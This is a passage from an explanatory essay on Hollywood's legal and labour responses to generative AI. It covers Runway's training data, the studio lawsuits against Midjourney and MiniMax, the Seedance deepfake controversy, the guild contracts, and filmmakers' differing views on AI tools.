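In July 2024, before Runway had a studio as a customer, 404 Media reported on a leaked company spreadsheet that listed thousands of YouTube channels, including some belonging to Disney and Netflix, as well as sources of pirated films. A former employee said Runway had collected the channels so that software could download their videos for training. 404 Media couldn't confirm that every video on the list went into Gen-3, the model Runway was then selling, so the spreadsheet is good evidence of what Runway wanted to use but weaker evidence of what it did use. If the report is right about the pirated films, that detail matters more after Alsup's ruling, which treated the source of copies separately from their use in training.

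Lionsgate signed with Runway less than two months after the report. In their statements, both companies focused on Lionsgate's own catalogue, the part of the training data that nobody disputed.

Hollywood studios sued over AI-generated images before they sued over AI-generated video. On 11 June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which makes an image generator, in federal court in Los Angeles. It was the first such case from major Hollywood studios, but AI companies had already faced dozens of copyright suits, according to MLex's *Hollywood studios join copyright battles against GenAI by suing Midjourney* (2025), including one that visual artists brought against Midjourney in 2023. Georgetown Law noted that Disney, which it called the most notorious litigator in the field, had joined forces with its rivals.

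The complaint covers both questions about Vader. *Hollywood Joins AI Copyright Fight*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that it accuses Midjourney of training on "countless" unauthorized copies. *Disney and Universal sue AI firm Midjourney for copyright infringement* (Chen and O'Brien, 2025) reports that it also accuses the company of distributing "endless unauthorized copies" of characters including Vader and the Minions. The studios allege direct infringement, meaning that Midjourney does the copying, and secondary infringement, meaning that it's responsible for copying by its users. They can rely on the second claim if the court decides that the user makes the picture.

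*Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) singles out one of the studios' examples, the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". The prompt is clever because a picture that looks like a frame of Star Wars is evidence about the training data as well as the output. But Midjourney could argue that someone who asks for a screenshot is trying to get a copy. That argument would be weaker if a prompt for "a hairy alien co-pilot" still produced Chewbacca.

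Midjourney pleaded fair use in its answer that August. It argued that the studios couldn't profit from AI tools while attacking the way companies train them, and added that dozens of its subscribers appeared to have Disney or Universal email addresses. Whether or not that helps Midjourney legally, it suggests that studio employees were using a product their employers' lawyers described as piracy.

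In September 2025 Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own suit against Midjourney, and the three studios jointly sued MiniMax, a Chinese company that had advertised its video generator, Hailuo, as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket." Disney was deciding case by case which AI companies to oppose. In the same week that it announced its agreement with OpenAI, its lawyers sent Google a letter demanding that it stop infringing Disney's copyrights.

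The studios also sent ByteDance a letter. In February 2026 an Irish filmmaker typed two sentences into Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video model, and posted the result, a 15-second clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. The screenwriter Rhett Reese wrote, "It's likely over for us." The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise* cites Kilkenny's report on the "swift and fierce" reaction, which included statements from the Motion Picture Association and SAG-AFTRA. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported that six studios demanded an end to training on their works. ByteDance paused Seedance's planned global release to work on safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Lights, Camera, Algorithm as AI Joins the Film Crew*, but later added the model to its video editor, CapCut. Copyright is a limited remedy for such a clip, because the fight may not copy any film and the actors' strongest complaint is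 about the use of their faces, which other laws cover.

### What the guilds and the filmmakers want

The Writers Guild attacked the Disney agreement on the day it was announced. It said OpenAI had taken its members' work for training and that Disney now appeared to be approving the theft. SAG-AFTRA was milder and said it would monitor the deal. The difference makes sense because the deal excluded actors' faces and voices, while any licence to use a character includes the work of the writers who invented it. Studios usually own what their writers produce, so they can license a character without asking its creator, who may also receive nothing from a lawsuit that ends in a licence.

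SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract requires studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica and to pay for using it. The Writers Guild's contract from the same year bars studios from making writers use AI, and from treating a chatbot's text as a writer's work when deciding credit and pay. Neither contract settled whether studios could license old films for AI training, though the Writers Guild reserved the right to argue that they couldn't. SAG-AFTRA opened talks on a new contract in February 2026, with AI safeguards among the central issues, PYMNTS reported. The guilds' contracts bind only the studios that sign them, not OpenAI, ByteDance or independent filmmakers, so the guilds also need the courts and public pressure.

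Some filmmakers are much keener on the tools. The producer Cary Woods (2026), in *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, asks what AI could put on screen that was impossible before. He points to Steven Soderbergh's documentary about John Lennon's last interview, which uses generated video alongside archive material. Woods accepts that artists have legitimate concerns about consent and pay, but compares AI with sound, digital cameras and computer effects, none of which removed the need for creative vision. That is true, but it doesn't address the worry about jobs, since thousands of cinema musicians lost theirs after sound arrived.

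In *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions* (Loving, 2026), the director Eliza McNitt says AI tools let her "communicate so much more clearly with my crew". A director who can show a designer a moving picture instead of describing one has an advantage, and still works with the designer. The filmmakers on McNitt's panel also objected to Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whom Astin had dismissed as a "synthetic construct". According to the headline, one of them proposed unplugging her.

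Steven Spielberg's position is close to theirs. He told an audience in March 2026 that he was against AI "if it replaces a creative individual" but saw its value in many disciplines, Axios reported. It is hard to decide who counts as a creative individual. A director certainly does, but some people who take this position may not include the storyboard artist whom Zeitchik worries about.

Kathleen Kennedy, the former head of Lucasfilm, tried to get the two sides to agree on a rule. She quietly brought together Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley, and in August 2026 the group published a framework that favours AI under human control. Rushfield (2026) broke the news in *First Look* as a member of the group, so his account is well informed but hardly detached. Most studios could accept "human control" without changing much, because a production that replaced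 four illustrators with one person typing prompts would still have a human in control of it.
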